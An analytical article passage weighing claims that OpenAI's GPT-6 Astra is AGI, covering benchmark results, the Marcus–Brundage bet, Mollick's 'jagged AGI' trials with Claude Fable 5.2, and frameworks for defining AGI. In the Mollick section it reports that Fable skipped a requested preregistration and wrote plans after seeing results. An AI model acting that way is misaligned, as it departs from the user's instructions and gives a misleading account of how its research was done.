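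Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. These gains are useful, but a seven-point rise doesn't look like a system crossing the threshold to AGI.

For some of the older tests, AGI Society has evidence only from earlier GPT models. These include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something its designers can't explain. Some tests on its list would also need a body. Steve Wozniak's coffee test, for example, requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, which Astra could not attempt without a robot. Tests that nobody has run don't count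 as failures, but they can't support the claim that AGI has arrived.

AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other models. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped formalize and check it. Even if the proof is correct, it is stronger evidence about OpenAI's research than about the system Brockman and Huang were describing.

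### Ten tasks and a threshold of eight

One test on the list does have a pass mark. Marcus and Brundage devised it for a bet at 10:1 odds on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was much more optimistic than Marcus. Their ten tasks are, in short:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists, and summarize it accurately.
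2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries without obvious invented facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human help.
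8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help.
9. Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human help.
10. Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

AGI Society reports that they consider eight successes strong evidence of generality. Marcus, who is a party to the bet, thinks Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. The judges have until the end of 2027. Astra's best claims are probably to the video game task, because of ARC-AGI-3, and to the proof task, because of its work on Navier–Stokes. Neither claim is settled, because ARC-AGI-3's games are much simpler than most commercial ones, and formalizing one proof doesn't show that a system can formalize any proof it is given.

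Three of the ten tasks require work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, so even a system that did the other seven perfectly would have to do something almost no human can do to reach the threshold of eight. Several readers reasonably objected to this when Marcus and Brundage published the bet. Although eight successes would be good evidence of AGI, a system's failure to get past seven would be only weak evidence against it.

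Another reader pointed out that the bet has no required success rate. A single brief with no invented cases might be a fluke. The same model could pass if the judges accept one success in 20 attempts and fail if they require all 20.

### Mollick's "jagged AGI"

In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked in his newsletter One Useful Thing whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was AGI. Unlike Brockman and Huang, he began with a definition: an AGI would match "most human experts" at the majority of intellectual work that people do on a computer. He acknowledged that this leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most of what jobs involve. He concluded that Fable was "almost" AGI, or what he calls jagged AGI, because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

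He had used the model before its public release and set it some large projects:

- **Hardware:** Fable turned a small USB keyboard into a game console. Mollick knew of no public instructions, so it read the code of the apps that control the keyboard. It wrote six games that worked on the first try.
- **Business:** He asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read agendas from 201 local governments for the first issues.
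- **Literature:** It rebuilt a notoriously hard course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with material on 35 major works.
- **Research:** It wrote a paper on the fees for registering a company. When Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17%, but later records of business activity showed no comparable rise.

Fable's weaknesses were mostly in taste and judgment. Its first version of the Auden course was accurate but joyless, and its second was a childish game about ringing bells. It confidently explained the rhythm of poems without checking what Auden had said about them. Its research paper ran to 182 pages because it added a new analysis after every criticism and never cut anything. Fable also failed to preregister the study as Mollick had asked, and wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results. It could usually fix a problem in minutes, but in the Auden project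 it didn't notice the problems itself.

These trials are good evidence of breadth, since one model did respectable work in electronics, business, literature and economics. They are weaker evidence of depth. Mollick judged most of the results himself, and he compared the business plan with the work of MBA students and the paper with that of second-year PhD students. Both are lower standards than "most human experts". No human, including Mollick, had fully checked the paper.

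Mollick also stopped the business trial before launch because he worried that the service would take people's money and give them little in return. The trial therefore shows that Fable could plan a business, but not that it could run one for a year, which would have tested its autonomy, persistence and reliability. Mollick doubted that Fable could run one consistently without help.

### What a claim has to specify

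*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the June 2026 paper by Aguilera Briones, offers a way to compare these claims. He argues that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" hides choices about which tasks, which humans, and what conditions to use. Those choices largely determine the answer. He also asks who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who can check it, and who may revise it.

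Anyone making a claim about AGI should also specify how much help the system may have, because OpenAI's charter requires autonomy and Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" does not.

| Claim or test | Tasks | People compared with | Role of autonomy | Who decides, or can revise the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman (earlier in 2026) | Almost any intellectual task on a computer | Not stated | Not stated | Users, as he said in September |
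| Huang (March) | Creating a $1 billion company | Not stated | An agent does the work | Not stated |
| Marcus and Brundage | At least eight of ten | Varies by task | Little or no human help on three tasks | Judges, by the end of 2027 |
| Mollick | Most intellectual tasks on a computer | Most human experts | Not stated | Not stated |

The rule for revision is easy to overlook, but it is needed because the evidence can change. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found five altered figures. Astra's hallucination rate, meaning how often it invents facts, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. These may have been honest corrections, but someone who had declared AGI based on the 2% figure would have needed a rule for withdrawing the claim.

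Aguilera Briones says that profiting from a definition doesn't make it false, but does make it less suitable as a public standard. That applies to Brockman, whose company sells Astra, and to Huang, whose company sold the chips OpenAI used to train Astra. Marcus also has an interest, since he has bet on the other side.

### The announcement as five claims

People arguing about Astra can accept the same test results and still disagree, often because they rely on different dimensions. "AGI has arrived" could mean any or all of the following.

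| Dimension | Claim | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Astra can do most kinds of intellectual work | Brockman, for. Marcus, against |
| Depth | It does that work as well as a stated group of people | Mollick, partly for (about Fable 5.2) |
| Autonomy | It needs little supervision | Huang's March definition requires this |
| Persistence | It keeps what it learns from one task to the next | Huxiu, against |
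| Reliability | It rarely fails, and its failures do little harm | Marcus, against |

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues from breadth alone. He tells Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". Predicting the next word requires extensive knowledge of the world, so in his view a model that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. By this argument, Astra is AGI, but so were its 2023 predecessors, and September 2026 was not a turning point. Morris and colleagues rejected a similar argument because the 2023 models were so often wrong.

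The research firm Forrester concedes more than it seems to in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Systems at the first of its four stages, "competent AGI", work within a specific domain under close supervision. That requires little autonomy and not much breadth, though breadth is what the "general" in AGI normally refers to. According to Diario TI, the firm's analysts also accept that Astra retains what it learns only for a session and is still unreliable at collaborating.

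Two other critics rely partly on qualities outside the five dimensions. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet and would learn much better than people from much less. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't address this objection, because ARC Prize counts the actions a system takes during a game, not everything it read beforehand. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, says Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. With the first point he nearly concedes that Astra is AGI, because many definitions require only that a system match people, and Goertzel is an expert.

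### The case for and against

Supporters' strongest claim is that Astra meets the Competent level in the Levels of AGI, which requires a system to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. That level doesn't require autonomy, long-term memory or a body. Astra can answer nearly all the research-level mathematics questions in FrontierMath's hardest tier and learn unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people. It can also use ordinary office software and write programs. No person is good at everything either, and few could pass the tests some critics propose. Supporters can also reply that we can't call 41.4% on AutomationBench a failing grade without knowing what a typical office worker would score under the same rules.

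That last reply also shows the main weakness of the case. Testing the claim requires a list of tasks to define "most cognitive tasks" and a human baseline for the "median skilled adult", and Brockman and Huang supplied neither. Astra's most impressive results come from problems with known answers and games with fixed rules, where success is easy to check. Its results are less impressive when the work is messier or has to be right every time. For example, on the repeated business tasks described in the section on reliability, its estimated chance of 20 successes in a row was below 50%.

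The case against the announcement, as Brockman and Huang made it, is stronger, because people who claim that something has happened should be able to say what it was. Whether Astra is a Competent AGI is still an open question. Researchers could test this by agreeing on a broad list of tasks and giving them to Astra and to people who do that work for a living. A good result would still not meet the standard in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to be autonomous and to outperform people, not just match them.
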